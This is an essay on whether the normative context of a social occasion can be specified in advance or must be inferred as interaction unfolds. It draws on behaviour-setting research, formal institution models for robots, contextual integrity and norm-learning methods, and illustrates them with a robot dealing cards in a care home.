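# Whether a normative context can be identified in advance or must be recognised as interaction unfolds

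## What a normative context is, and what could be known about it in advance

A normative context is the kind of occasion, with its place, roles and activity, that determines which norms apply. People lower their voices in a library, wait their turn at a counter, and tell a doctor things they would not tell a stranger on a train. They usually know what kind of occasion they are in and notice when it turns into another, though they can rarely say how. Whether anyone could identify the context beforehand, or whether people have to recognise it as they interact, is a question for ethics, sociology and psychology, and has become a practical one for engineers who build robots to work among people.

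Suppose four residents of a care home are playing cards in the common room while a robot deals, keeps score and sometimes jokes. The players have been teasing one another all afternoon. When Arthur forgets which suit is trumps, Joan says he would lose his head if it were loose, and he laughs along with the others. A few hands later, she says he will be forgetting his wife's name next. Arthur puts down his cards and looks out of the window. Nobody laughs, and from then on teasing is no longer acceptable, at least towards Arthur. The setting and the people are the same as before, but a joke the robot would have made ten minutes earlier will probably hurt him again if the robot makes it now.

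The scene is invented but close to existing work. Banck, Ganal and colleagues tested a card-playing agent with older adults, who felt more social presence when the agent had a physical body and thought it more competent when it talked sociably. Their system uses software to detect the cards. Card detection alone would not pick up Joan's remark, since no card has moved. Iversen, in *Playful framings of social robots in dementia care*, asks how patients and care-givers in care homes arrive at a shared definition of the situation when they interact with robot animals, instead of treating the robot as a stable object with a single function.

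Teasing is a useful case because the same words can lead to hostility or affection. *Just teasing*, a review article in *Psychological Bulletin*, defines a tease as a "playful provocation" in which one person remarks on something that matters to the other, a definition that allows for both outcomes. Kruger (2006) argues that the teaser is likely to be more aware than the target that the remark was only a joke, and that knowing this would probably give the target little comfort. Joan and Arthur can therefore have different ideas of what she was doing when she made the remark.

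### Norms, and whether any apply

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not to perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction (prevalence) and demand that one another follow it (normative demand). The second condition excludes mere habits and preferences. Taking milk in coffee is common, but it isn't a norm because nobody insists that others do it, whereas people do insist on queueing for the coffee. People often respond to a broken norm with a sanction, meaning an action or remark that conveys social approval or disapproval, but the definition doesn't require sanctions, so a norm that nobody has ever had to enforce still counts.

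Norms can prescribe, prohibit or permit actions, and they vary in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Malle and colleagues represent this with a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. They assign the number to an action A in a context C. At the start of the card game, teasing has a value of about 0.5 because it is allowed but not required. After Joan's second remark, the value falls towards 0. The action is still teasing, so the natural explanation is that the context has changed.

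An agent has to settle whether any norm applies before asking which one does. Seeing many people do the same thing is a poor guide. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. Malle and colleagues suggest that better signs of a norm are that people behave in very similar ways, that the behaviour burdens them or benefits others, or that someone complains when a person does otherwise. Suppose Arthur always sits by the window. This could be a habit, or others could regard the seat as his. A robot may not find out which until a newcomer takes the chair and somebody objects.

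There is some evidence that people distinguish what they are supposed to do in a setting from what they want to do there and what it brings to mind. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, showed people pictures of everyday scenes and asked what one is supposed to do there. In a follow-up, they asked other people either what they would want to do in the same scenes or what came to mind. The answers about wants overlapped with the answers about norms but were clearly distinguishable from them. Free associations differed from the norms even more. For the restaurant scene, only one of the ten most common prescriptions shared its content with any of the ten most common associations.

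An agent can also answer the first question correctly but not the second. When Arthur puts down his cards, the robot might recognise that something now governs what it may say, without knowing whether to apologise, change the subject, fetch a nurse or go on dealing.

### Contexts and cues

According to Malle, Bello and Scheutz, a context includes the space, the time, the type of event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role. The 2021 paper has a similar list that adds goals and social relations. A waiter and a customer in the same restaurant are supposed to do different things, so the experimenters did not rely on the pictures to convey roles. Before each scene, they told participants in words what their role was (a farm worker, for the harvest scene).

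Robotics researchers have used the term more loosely. In *The Social Context of Human–Robot Interactions*, Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2026) searched the field's main publication venues from 2012 to 2023 and selected 58 papers that made substantial use of the phrase "social context". Only four defined it. One equated it with the positions and velocities of the other agents, and another used the angle at which two agents approach each other. Thompson and colleagues define it as the attributes of the agents, of their environments and of the associations between them that influence the interaction. This is broader than a normative context because it includes things that influence an interaction without bearing on what anyone is supposed to do, such as a noisy room that makes people talk louder whatever the occasion.

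Their sorting of attributes still helps with the card game. Location, furniture and task objects belong to the environment, and none of these changes when Joan speaks. Arthur's feelings, an attribute of an agent, do change, and so does his relationship with Joan, an attribute of an association. Thompson and colleagues point out that the attributes of a social context can change over time and that robots cannot observe mental states directly. In this case, the robot cannot directly observe most of the change that matters.

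It has to rely on cues, which are observable features, such as an object, a role, a remark or a tone of voice, that count as evidence for one context over another. The cards lying face down on the table and the missing laugh are cues, but Arthur's hurt, which can't be observed directly, is not. Cues can mislead, since a player might also put down his cards because his tea has arrived.

How to tell one context from another is unsettled, even in theory. Of the 80 prescriptions people gave most often for eight scenes in the 2021 experiments, 87.5% appeared for only one scene, which suggests that norms are closely tied to particular contexts. But when the experimenters showed people norms from other scenes and asked whether they also applied to the current one, people said yes to about half. The eight scenes were also quite distinct (a cave, a library, a public restroom), and the pictures did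 not show a situation changing, such as someone becoming upset partway through. Malle and colleagues count what a context is and what makes two contexts the same among the hardest questions in cognitive science.

The card game shows why, because the afternoon can be described in two ways. In the first, there are two contexts, friendly banter and then an awkward gathering around a man who is hurt, each with its own norm about teasing. In the second, there is a single context, a friendly card game, with a single norm throughout, that teasing is fine until somebody minds. On the second description, neither the context nor the norm changed, and the robot only needed to notice that the norm's condition for stopping had been met. The next joke is forbidden under both descriptions, but each would have required someone to write down something different beforehand.

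### Three things one might know beforehand

Asking whether a context can be known in advance could refer to an agent's repertoire of contexts (the kinds it knows, each with its norms), the cues that mark each kind, or which context holds now. One of these can be fixed while another is left open.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest putting a robot to work in a limited domain such as a nursing home, with a small number of contexts and a store of fairly reliable indicators for each. The designers would then have specified the contexts and indicators before delivery. The robot would still have to identify which context it was in at any given moment, because applying the rule "if C then A" requires identifying when C holds.

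In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle ran a small simulation with two stipulated contexts, a library and a boardroom. Two software agents learned what is permitted in each while moving from one to the other. One agent always knew which context it was in, while the other was unsure around the threshold. Among the human participants whose answers supplied the data, 42% said that talking was permitted in the library, and all said it was permitted in the boardroom. The agent that always knew its context ended with an estimate for the library between 0.27 and 0.64, which includes the true figure of 0.42. The unsure agent's estimate was too high, between 0.57 and 0.78, because it had counted some of the talk around the threshold towards both contexts. Identifying the current context is separable from knowing its norms, but a mistake about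 which context holds can distort what an agent learns about the norms in its repertoire.

In the reverse case, which is just as common, the robot knows the name of the occasion but lacks the norms it needs. The activities board says "Cards, 2 p.m.", and a nurse can tell the robot that this is the card game, but its designers may have given it norms for card games and none for a card game that has turned hostile. The robot may instead lack the cues to tell banter from a quarrel. These four players may insult each other as a sign of affection, so even if the designers gave the robot separate entries for banter and for quarrels, it would still have to learn what friendliness sounds like at this table.

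On Monday, the staff could know that Thursday's game would involve teasing and that teasing sometimes goes wrong. They could also list some likely signs of trouble, such as a player who falls silent or stops playing. They could not know that a remark about Arthur's wife would make the teasing go wrong, or when it would come. But a nurse who had heard that she was ill might well have guessed that such a remark would cause trouble, so the boundary between what can and cannot be known in advance is not entirely firm. Whether a context is identified in advance or as interaction unfolds is therefore several questions, and one can consistently answer "in advance" for the repertoire and "as it unfolds" for the present context.

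### Fact, knowledge and design

People who disagree about contexts are sometimes answering different questions. The question of fact is whether a context exists before anyone acts, for example whether teasing is already allowed at a meeting when the chairs are still empty. The question of knowledge is whether anyone can know the context, if there is one, and from what evidence. The question of design is whether an engineer can write it into a machine.

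Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Perhaps Arthur's worry about his wife had put that subject out of bounds before Joan spoke, in which case there was a fact about the context that nobody at the table knew. People can also know things about a context that an engineer cannot yet write down. An experienced nurse walking past can tell that the game has turned unpleasant without being able to list the signs she went by, and in 2019 Malle and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew exactly how humans recognise contexts. A designer, meanwhile, can simply stipulate that this table is a card game between two and four o'clock. The robot may run on that rule for weeks without offending anyone, but we would learn very little from that about whether the context was there before the players sat down.

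The answer to the design question also changes as the technology improves. In 2019 Malle and colleagues thought that artificial agents could not yet recognise the relations that define a context, such as this person in this role doing this in this space. In 2026 Thompson and colleagues reported that models trained on both images and text were improving how robots understand scenes, though the models' reasoning remains opaque and data on how people feel about a robot's behaviour are scarce. Better scene understanding helps robots with cues, but it would not settle the factual question of what there is to recognise.

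### How the question reached robotics

In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) asked what the human capacity for norms consists of and how engineers might build it into robots. They listed context-sensitive activation and continuous updating among its properties. The 2019 paper made context-sensitive activation a requirement, so that the agent must recognise what context it is in and activate the norms that go with it. Later work in machine ethics raised the possibility that people and machines might have to negotiate what counts as a normative context.

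One position is that designers can fix contexts in advance, because places, roles and activities are regular enough to be listed with their norms before the robot arrives. A second is that the robot must infer the present context from cues, either by first identifying the occasion or by linking individual features directly to individual norms. A third is that the participants settle the context between them through what they say and do, so there is no complete context for the robot to detect until they have done so.

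The last position is that people tell what a situation requires by judgement rather than by classifying it. Arnold and Scheutz come close to this view in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, where they argue that the spirit of a norm often eludes rigid interpretation. A player who lays a hand on Arthur's arm has seen that he is hurt, and she can see this without naming the kind of occasion it has become.

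## The view that contexts can be fixed in advance

Much of social life is scheduled. *Enacting a social ecology*, an article on how places organise behaviour, gives the example of a mathematics lesson in classroom B6 on a Wednesday from 10.30 to 11.10. The classroom walls and the clock set the lesson's boundaries, and a pupil who joined the school that morning would know roughly how to behave in it. If most occasions are like this lesson, designers can list the kinds of occasion a robot will meet and write down the norms for each, leaving the robot little to work out for itself.

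### Barker's behaviour settings

The best evidence for this view comes from Roger Barker, an American psychologist. He had studied children in laboratories for more than a decade before he realised how little he knew about what they did the rest of the time. Between 1947 and 1973, he and his colleagues studied daily life in Oskaloosa, a small Kansas town that they called "Midwest" in their research. McGann, Lucas and colleagues recount in *People, places, things and communities* that Barker's theory grew out of observations of 16 children. According to the radio station KCUR (2017), the observers' minute-by-minute description of one seven-year-old boy's day filled a book of nearly 400 pages.

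Barker first assumed that he could trace a child's behaviour to what someone else had just said or done to the child, such as a teacher's instruction. But Heft, Hoch and colleagues (2014) report in *Can the Identity of a Behavior Setting Be Perceived* that children typically responded to fewer than half of these promptings with behaviour that matched them. Even so, the children mostly acted like pupils in class and like customers in shops, usually without anyone telling them to. Barker also noticed that one child's behaviour varied more between places than different children's behaviour varied within the same place. Knowing where a child was helped more in predicting her behaviour than knowing details about her.

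Barker used the term "behaviour setting" for a place and a recurring pattern of activity that fit each other, such as a music lesson or a church service. An empty classroom is not a behaviour setting, and neither is a crowd of children with nothing to do. The pattern also has to continue when the people change. A drugstore is still a drugstore after a new assistant takes over the till, so someone could describe it before knowing who will be in it.

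Barker thought each setting had a programme, a schedule of what happens there. In a card game, somebody deals, the players take turns, somebody writes down the score, and the next hand begins. The programme helps explain why personality predicts so little. A shy child and a boisterous child both have to sit down and listen for the lesson to go on, and in doing so they help create the lesson that constrains them. Personality may still influence which settings people choose and how cheerfully they take part.

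In *Navigating the normativity of behaviour settings*, Di Rienzo, Myin and van Dijk, who base their own account on three weeks of observation in a laboratory, cite the criticism that the programme presupposes what it is supposed to explain. Saying that people take turns because the programme requires it does not explain how the programme arose or what keeps it going. This is a fair objection to Barker's theory as an explanation, but it matters less to an engineer, because a robot can deal cards correctly even if nobody knows how card games came to have dealers.

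Barker's findings give the list-making designer less support if the robot needs to predict behaviour in detail. McGann and colleagues call the setting the single best predictor of a person's behaviour, but only "at a coarse grain of analysis". If we know that Joan is at the card table, we can infer that she will probably wait her turn, but not whether she will make a joke about Arthur's wife. The original observations also come from a small, traditional town, and McGann and colleagues point out that phones now let people take part in a second setting while sitting in the first.

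People also have to recognise a setting before they can act on its norms. Heft and colleagues tested whether people can do this from movement alone. They recorded how people moved around a bank lobby, a library reading room, a restaurant and an ice cream shop, and added a videotaped basketball practice. They turned each into a three-minute animation that left out all the furniture and walls and showed people as blue cylinders, with a red dot to show which way each person was looking. In the second of three experiments, 22 students rated how similar each animation was to five named settings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

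The students recognised basketball easily, rating it at 6.22, against 4.34 for the next-best option, a playground. For the library animation, they rated "library" at 5.00 and "bookstore" at 4.50, a small but statistically significant difference. They found the bank harder to recognise, rating "bank" at 4.50, which did not differ significantly from their ratings for an airport lounge, a playground or a fast food restaurant. In the third experiment, other students judged which activities would be appropriate in each animation, and for the bank they rated having a meeting and having coffee above depositing a cheque.

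Outside the experiment, people can see the counter and the signs, so the results probably understate how recognisable settings are. But physical surroundings can also mislead, as Heft and colleagues note, because people hold weddings in parks and raffles in churches. Basketball has explicit rules and a distinctive pattern of movement, whereas people in a bank lobby mostly stand and walk about. If those differences explain the results, occasions with explicit rules should be the easiest to list. These would include the play in a card game but not the conversation around it.

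### Writing an occasion down for a robot

Engineers have worked out in some detail how a robot could use such a list. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) describe each kind of occasion as an institution, a formal specification that leaves out who will take part and where. An engineer can then attach the specification to a concrete place and set of agents.

An institution has four components: artifacts (the objects it needs), roles, actions and norms. A norm applies a qualifier, such as "must" or "before", to statements about who does what with which object. Suppose a designer wrote an institution for the card game. It might include the following norms:

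- must(Dealer, deals, Pack)
- before((Dealer, deals, Pack), (Player, plays, Card))
- exactly one Dealer, and between two and four Players

The designer then describes the common room, which Tomic and colleagues would call the domain. It contains agents, physical objects and behaviours, and specifies which agent can perform which behaviour with which object. It also includes state variables for whatever can change, such as where the pack is or whether the robot is speaking.

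The next step, grounding, links the institution to the domain.

| In the institution | In the common room |
|---|---|
| Dealer | the robot |
| Player | Joan, Arthur and the two other residents |
| deals | the robot's behaviour of handing out cards |
| plays | putting a card face up on the table |
| Pack | the blue pack from the cupboard |

Grounding gives ordinary things a meaning within the game, so putting down a piece of card counts as playing a trump. Tomic and colleagues use the example of children who decide to play football in a meadow and let two trees count as goalposts. The same football institution could be grounded in a stadium or in a competition between robots.

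Before the game starts, the software can check whether the grounding is admissible. Every agent must be able to do what its role obliges it to do, and every role must have the right number of agents. If the robot's gripper cannot hold cards, the robot cannot be the dealer. The check would also fail if only one resident turned up.

An admissible grounding means that the players could follow the norms, but not that they do. To check this, Tomic and colleagues use the idea of a trajectory, which records the value of every state variable at each moment over some interval. They define the meaning of a norm as the set of trajectories that satisfy it. For example, "must(Dealer, deals, Pack)" covers all the trajectories in which the dealer deals at least once. Conduct adheres to the institution if its trajectory belongs to the set for every norm:

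(I, τ) ∈ ⟦n⟧ for every n in Norms

Here I is the interval, τ gives the state at each moment in it, and ⟦n⟧ is the set of trajectories that satisfy norm n.

Tomic and colleagues illustrate this with two short picture stories about a trade. In both, a small robot gives cash to a woman called Sally. The stories differ only in the last picture, where Sally hands over a battery in one and hands back the cash in the other. Only the story with the battery satisfies the norms of trading. The software has to assess the whole sequence of actions, because handing over cash can be part of a trade or of something else.

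A robot can also use the norms to plan, by searching for a trajectory that satisfies them all. Tomic and colleagues demonstrated this with a chasing game in which a runner has to visit letters on the floor and say a word beginning with each one before a catcher arrives. They first assigned both roles to robots. To let a child play as the runner, they only had to change that assignment. The norms stayed the same, which is an advantage of writing them without reference to particular players.

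It is less clear how the designer should handle teasing. As long as teasing is only permitted, the designer can leave it out of the norms. To make the robot stop after Joan's second remark, the designer could add a state variable for whether a player is hurt and a norm that excludes every trajectory in which the robot teases a player after that variable becomes true. Or the designer could write a second institution for comforting someone and have the robot switch to it. These options correspond to the two descriptions of the afternoon, as one context with a condition attached or as two contexts.

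Both options are easy to write down, but the framework does not yet supply anything to set the variable to "hurt" or trigger the switch. In the chasing game, the researchers gave the robots the grounding. They name the problem of recognising which institution is under way, using the example of two people with a ball who might be playing football, basketball or tennis, but concentrate on checking conduct against an institution already known. The check gives only a yes or no answer, so it has no obvious place for conduct that people merely frown upon.

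### Leaving the robot less to recognise

If recognising the context is difficult, designers can try to give the robot less to recognise. Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest starting in a limited domain such as a nursing home, which shortens the list of contexts. A robot that never leaves the common room might need entries for cards, meals, visits and the medication round, but none for courtrooms or building sites. Staff can help further by keeping one table for cards and telling the robot when a game begins. People already announce contexts to each other, as when a chairperson declares a meeting open.

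Tomic and colleagues think building robots around specific norms would be neither sensible nor economical, because it would limit where people could use them. But a manufacturer could build a general robot and still load only the institutions that a particular care home needs. A more serious problem is that restricting the robot to one place does not restrict what people do there. Residents who live together for years will quarrel, flirt and grieve in the same common room, so even a physically small domain may include most of the situations that make social life difficult.

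Another approach is to let the user choose the context. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a phone with two apps, labelled "Tech Support" and "Comedy Writing Assistant". Both run on the same language model, and either could do the other's job. By opening one, the user signals what kind of interaction she expects and accepts its norms. She therefore has little reason to complain if she asks the comedy app for help with her computer and gets a joke.

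Leibo and colleagues use the example to argue for specialised applications. They think a single standard of appropriateness for every use would produce a "lowest common denominator" model that satisfies no audience because it has to suit too many. Their argument is only about appropriateness, since they accept that one general model might be able to perform all the tasks.

I see nothing wrong with the example, but choosing an app settles the context only at the start.

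A user might open the comedy app to write a funny speech for her father's birthday and mention halfway through that he has just gone into hospital. She is still in the comedy app, but most of the jokes are now out of place. Leibo and colleagues already count people's current feelings as part of the context, and note that it may be wrong to raise a difficult topic with someone who is sad or frightened. With a shared robot, one person also chooses for everyone, so a nurse can select "Cards" on the robot's screen without Arthur having accepted anything.

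### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who works on technology, has a theory of privacy that relies on established kinds of context. She introduced it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and extended it in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that privacy is about whether information flows appropriately, although people often think of it as secrecy or as control over information about oneself. In her view, whether a flow is appropriate depends on the social sphere in which people share the information, such as healthcare, education or family life.

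In her theory, a norm of information flow must specify the sphere, the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared (in confidence, for example). A flow that breaks the norms of its sphere violates contextual integrity, even if the information was never secret.

Suppose Arthur has told a nurse that his wife is ill. The nurse may tell the doctor who treats them both. If the robot has access to the care records and explains to the other players why Arthur is upset, the same information reaches different people, and he has good reason to feel betrayed. A designer could forbid the robot in advance from sharing information from care records at the card table. The rule would apply during the banter and after it, so the robot could follow it without noticing that the mood had changed. This is perhaps the best kind of norm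 to fix in advance.

One objection is that spheres overlap and people disagree about their boundaries. A care home is a medical institution, a business and the place where its residents live. A nurse who has known Arthur for ten years may also be his friend, and friendship and nursing have different norms about what she may repeat.

Nissenbaum accepts that contexts can overlap and conflict. But because contexts have purposes and values as well as norms, she argues, people can ask which flow of information better serves a context's purposes. She gives established norms the benefit of the doubt, but they can lose it if another practice serves those purposes better. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015), she argues that "context" should mean a social domain, though companies might take it to mean a technical platform, an industry or their own business model. If a company could define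 the context by its business model, it would in effect be writing the norms that are supposed to constrain it.

Her reply works well where people agree on the purpose. Few people would dispute that healthcare exists to make patients better, and patients who fear gossip may hide their symptoms. But residents and managers may disagree about whether a care home should put safety first or let people live as they please. Considering the home's purpose then improves their debate but doesn't give the designer a norm to write down.

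### Two settings in one room

A doctor might be giving a family bad news at the next table during the card game. The robot's location and the time of day do not distinguish the two occasions, and a joke that suits the card players could be cruel if the family overhears it.

Barker's theory has a good answer to this, because his team developed instruments for telling a single setting with several activities from several settings in the same place. The main criterion is interdependence, or how far a change in one part affects the rest. If Joan leaves the card table, the other players have to stop or deal again, but the doctor can carry on talking, so the room contains two settings. *Through the Magical Pink Walkway* (Harrison, 2020) applies the same reasoning to a shopping mall in Hong Kong, treating it as a structure containing many settings, as Barker had treated the schools and churches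 of Midwest. A designer could likewise ground two institutions in the common room, with different people in each.

The answer is weaker when one person belongs to both settings. If a nurse brings Arthur his tablets in the middle of a hand, he is both a player and a patient. Tomic and colleagues acknowledge that institutions often apply together, as when children playing a game at school must still follow the school's rules, but they leave the relation between institutions to later work. The natural solution is to give the surrounding institution priority, so that the care home's rules on medication override the order of play. This works when one occasion is clearly part of the other, but it gives less guidance when a player reads a message from his daughter under the table, because neither the game nor the family conversation is part of the other.

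### An occasion on no list

Nobody can list every occasion, but a designer may not need to, since most new occasions are variations on old ones. The mall in Harrison's study had a temporary cosmetics store, open for a week in March 2019, where customers could try on make-up and take selfies among artificial cherry blossom. Barker's observers would not have come across anything like it in 1950s Kansas, but Harrison could describe it using Barker's criteria, and anyone who knows how to behave in a shop would know most of what to do there. Barker also grouped settings by kind, so two fire stations in one town counted as the same kind. A list of kinds can therefore cover many places that its compilers never saw.

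The designer can add a fallback for situations that fit no entry, so that the robot stops joking, keeps to norms that hold almost everywhere, and calls a nurse. A new member of staff would probably do much the same. Malle and colleagues' picture experiments lend this approach some support, since many norms carried over from one scene to another.

The fallback only helps if the robot can detect that no entry fits. Suppose Arthur's wife dies, and a week later the four friends sit down at their usual table and play a few hands in her memory. The cards, the players and the time of day all match the entry for a card game, so the robot would have no reason to call anyone and might open with a joke.

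### Lists written by people who are not there

Joan and Arthur did not write the robot's list, and the people who did may never have met them. An outsider could easily record their friendly insults as hostility. Barker's theory does little to prevent this kind of mistake. McGann and colleagues criticise it for treating people as a very passive medium through which the routines of a setting run, so it explains little about how those people see the occasion.

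But people often follow norms that somebody else made. The residents did not invent the rules of their card game, and most people who keep quiet in a library did not help decide that they should. People can accept such norms because the norms suit what they are doing, and because they can usually change them among themselves, as many families do when they adopt house rules for card games.

The best response is therefore to let the people present change the list. Leibo and colleagues propose letting communities customise what their AI systems treat as appropriate, within limits set by companies and governments. Users could do this partly through sanctions. In the care home, the manufacturer might supply the rules of the game and a ban on repeating medical information, and the residents could decide how much teasing they want.

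This answers much of the objection, though the residents would still be deciding before the game. Arthur might sincerely agree that jokes about his marriage are fine and then learn that his wife is ill. The rule he helped to write would then mislead the robot, and only something he says or does at the table could correct the robot.

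## The view that the context must be inferred from cues

A guest who arrives late at a house full of people eating and talking may take the gathering for a party, then notice the dark clothes and realise that it is a wake. It was already a wake when he came in, so his first impression was wrong. Such mistakes are a good reason to think that there is a fact about which context holds, even if an agent has to discover it on the spot. Similarly, an illness exists before a doctor diagnoses it, but she can identify it only through symptoms, which appear one at a time and are sometimes misleading.

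Someone who takes this view can keep the designer's list, but the robot cannot tell from the list alone which entry applies after Joan's second remark. It also cannot use a norm against teasing a hurt player until it has established that Arthur is hurt. On this view, the robot is meant to infer both from cues.

### Classifying the occasion or responding to its features

Malle and colleagues describe two ways an agent can work out from what it observes which norms to follow. One is to classify the occasion as a whole. The agent collects features from the room and from what it already knows (a pack of cards, four people round a table, two o'clock on a Thursday) until one context is more likely than any other, and then activates all the norms stored for that context. Malle and colleagues think it more plausible that the agent combines these features into an overall likelihood than that it checks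 them against a list of requirements. It can then recognise a card game that lacks some of the usual features. With a checklist that required four players, a score sheet and a green cloth, it would fail to recognise a game between three people at a bare table.

The other way is to let single features activate single norms, without the agent judging what kind of occasion it is. Malle and colleagues give a chair, someone else's phone and a person giving a speech as examples of such features. The agent then relies on the right features occurring together. Cards usually come with opponents, turns and a score, so the norms that each of these activates should add up to the norms of a card game.

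It is hard to tell whether people respond to single features or to whole contexts. Psychologists have found that the sight of a library can trigger the norm of being quiet, and that litter on the floor can trigger the norm against littering. Litter seems to be a single feature. A library seems to be a whole context, though people may be responding to features of it, such as the bookshelves and silent readers.

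Responding to features has an advantage when two occasions overlap. If a nurse brings Arthur his tablets in the middle of a hand, the cards activate the norm of waiting for him to play and the tablets activate the norm of not discussing his medication with the others. The robot can follow both without deciding whether he is a player or a patient. But many features have no fixed norm. A raised voice calls for one response when somebody has won and another when somebody has been insulted, so the robot needs some idea of the occasion before it can use the feature. Some moral philosophers go further and hold that a feature's moral weight can change from case to case.

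Malle and colleagues also suggest that an agent could combine the two approaches, with norms and contexts each narrowing down the other. Suppose the robot enters the common room and first notices a pack of cards and a pencil. These activate a few norms, such as not looking at another person's hand. Few occasions have that norm, so a card game becomes likely. The robot can then look for features that would distinguish a card game from other possibilities, such as a dealer or a pile of tricks, instead of examining everything in the room. It can also predict that, if this is a card game, the residents should be hiding their cards from each other. If they are laying them face up and naming the pictures, it may be a memory exercise, and the robot should revise its view of the occasion and the norms.

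Inferring the context from cues saves an agent a lot of work. Contexts often depend on relations between things, but a scene contains far more relations than an agent could check, and some become visible only over time. To see that Joan's second joke was worse than her first, the robot has to connect a remark about forgetting a name with one several hands earlier about forgetting trumps. There are also many norms. Malle and colleagues warn that an agent that compared every possible action with every norm it knew could soon face a computational explosion, whereas an agent with a context in mind has only a small set of norms to consult.

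Malle and colleagues hypothesise that norms may form a network in people's minds, in which a link between two norms represents the chance that both are active in the same context. Norms that most people share would lie at the core of each cluster, with weaker ones around the edge. If so, a few activated norms could activate the norms linked to them even before the agent could name the context. They acknowledge that little is known about how such networks are organised in humans.

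Inferring the context from norms depends on how much norms differ between contexts. Sarathy and colleagues report that, of the seven prescriptions people most often gave for each of eight scenes, 95% came up for only one scene. For permissions, the figure was 84%. But in the picture experiments described earlier, people also accepted about half of the norms from other scenes when asked directly. Banter and a hurtful game of cards share almost all their norms, since in both the players must follow suit, wait their turn and keep their cards hidden. Only the norm about teasing differs, and that is the norm the robot is trying to find out. At this table, therefore, the norms do little to identify the context, and the robot must rely on faces, voices and pauses.

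The agent may also favour cues that fit its first guess. A robot that has settled on "friendly card game" will attend to the cards and the score, and may miss the man looking out of the window. Selective attention makes the search faster, but it makes a wrong first guess harder to correct unless the robot also watches for evidence against it.

### Completing the pattern

Leibo and colleagues offer a third account. They model a person as having something like a large language model in her head, a system that has learned from past sequences of words what is likely to come next. She predicts what someone like her would do in a situation like this one, and does it. They call this predictive pattern completion. On this account, she may never choose a context from a list or look up a norm. They present the account as a useful way of modelling people but do not claim that it describes how people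 really are.

In the model, each new observation brings relevant memories into a "global workspace", a temporary collection of everything that bears on the present decision. The agent then generates an action as a continuation of what is there:

a ~ p(· | o, z)

Here o is the latest observation, z is the rest of the workspace, and p is the agent's learned model of what follows what. The symbol ~ means the agent draws its action a from the model's predictions.

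Leibo and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have the same effect at this table, but it would also affect what she does with apples elsewhere. In this example, the model has no separate store for norms, and both the request and the prohibition are sentences in the workspace.

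For the card game, the workspace might contain Joan's two remarks, Arthur's laugh at the first, his putting down his cards after the second, and a memory that his wife has been in hospital. A system that has learned from many stories about people hurting each other's feelings would be unlikely to continue with another joke about forgetfulness. Nobody would need to write an entry for hostile card games or a list of the signs of distress.

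This account still leaves room for classifying contexts. Leibo and colleagues build on an older theory of decision making, by March and Olsen, in which people act as if they had asked themselves what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. The agent can use its prediction model to answer the first question, write down the answer and use it in choosing an action. It is then classifying the occasion, but its answer can be any description that language allows, such as "a friendly game that has just gone wrong for Arthur", whereas a classifier with a fixed repertoire could return only one of its labels. The agent can also skip this step. Leibo and colleagues think that people usually act appropriately fast and without deliberation, and save careful thought about other minds for unfamiliar situations where a lot is at stake.

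They make an exception for family and friends. An agent can get by with general norms among strangers, but what is appropriate among people who know each other depends on their history, so the agent needs to represent each person's relationships and present emotions. Joan and Arthur have been insulting each other at the card table for years, and a robot that knew only how card players generally behave would misjudge them in both directions.

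The main drawback is that the reasons for an action become harder to examine. If the robot makes the wrong joke, the fault could lie in the memories it retrieved, in what it learned during training, or in how it described the situation. A nurse could tell the robot to be more cautious, but she might not have a number to adjust, as she would with the filter described below.

### Learning norms from uncertain evidence

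The discussion so far has assumed that the agent knows which norms belong to a context or a feature, but it must also learn them, often from incomplete evidence. Malle and colleagues point out that people who comply with a prohibition usually leave nothing to observe. If no resident ever jokes about Arthur's wife, the robot cannot tell whether such jokes are forbidden or have never occurred to anyone. It would learn the answer from a rebuke, but only after someone had been hurt, and few people would want a robot to learn by trial and error in a care home. Malle and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot a starting set of norms, which it can revise by observing people, receiving instruction and asking for advice.

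To do this well, an agent should distinguish having no evidence about a norm from having evidence that points both ways. A single number does not do this, since 0.5 could mean either. Sarathy and colleagues use an interval. They write a norm as

N = D_C^[α, β] A

where A is an action, C is the context, and D is a deontic operator, which marks the action as obligatory, forbidden or permissible. The numbers α and β come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical framework that allows an agent to leave part of its belief uncommitted. The lower number, α, is the weight of the evidence for the norm. The upper number, β, is 1 minus the weight of the evidence against it.

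Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot is considering whether teasing is permissible at this table. It puts a weight of 0.5 on evidence that teasing is permissible and 0.2 on evidence that it isn't, and leaves 0.3 uncommitted because some of what it saw was ambiguous. Then α is 0.5 and β is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which gives the interval [0.5, 0.8]. Complete ignorance would give [0, 1], and plentiful, evenly divided evidence would give [0.5, 0.5].

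The agent updates the interval by taking a weighted average of its old belief and the new observation. In a simple case, it might give the old belief a weight of 0.9 and the observation 0.1. Starting from [0, 1], it sees Joan tease Arthur and everyone laugh, which it counts as a clear endorsement, and moves to [0.1, 1]. Then a player objects to a joke, and the interval becomes [0.09, 0.9]. Each clear observation makes the interval a tenth narrower, whether it is an endorsement or an objection, so the width reflects how much evidence the agent has and the midpoint reflects what that evidence favours. Sarathy and colleagues also let the agent give some sources more weight than others, so the robot could trust a nurse or a printed sign more than a visitor.

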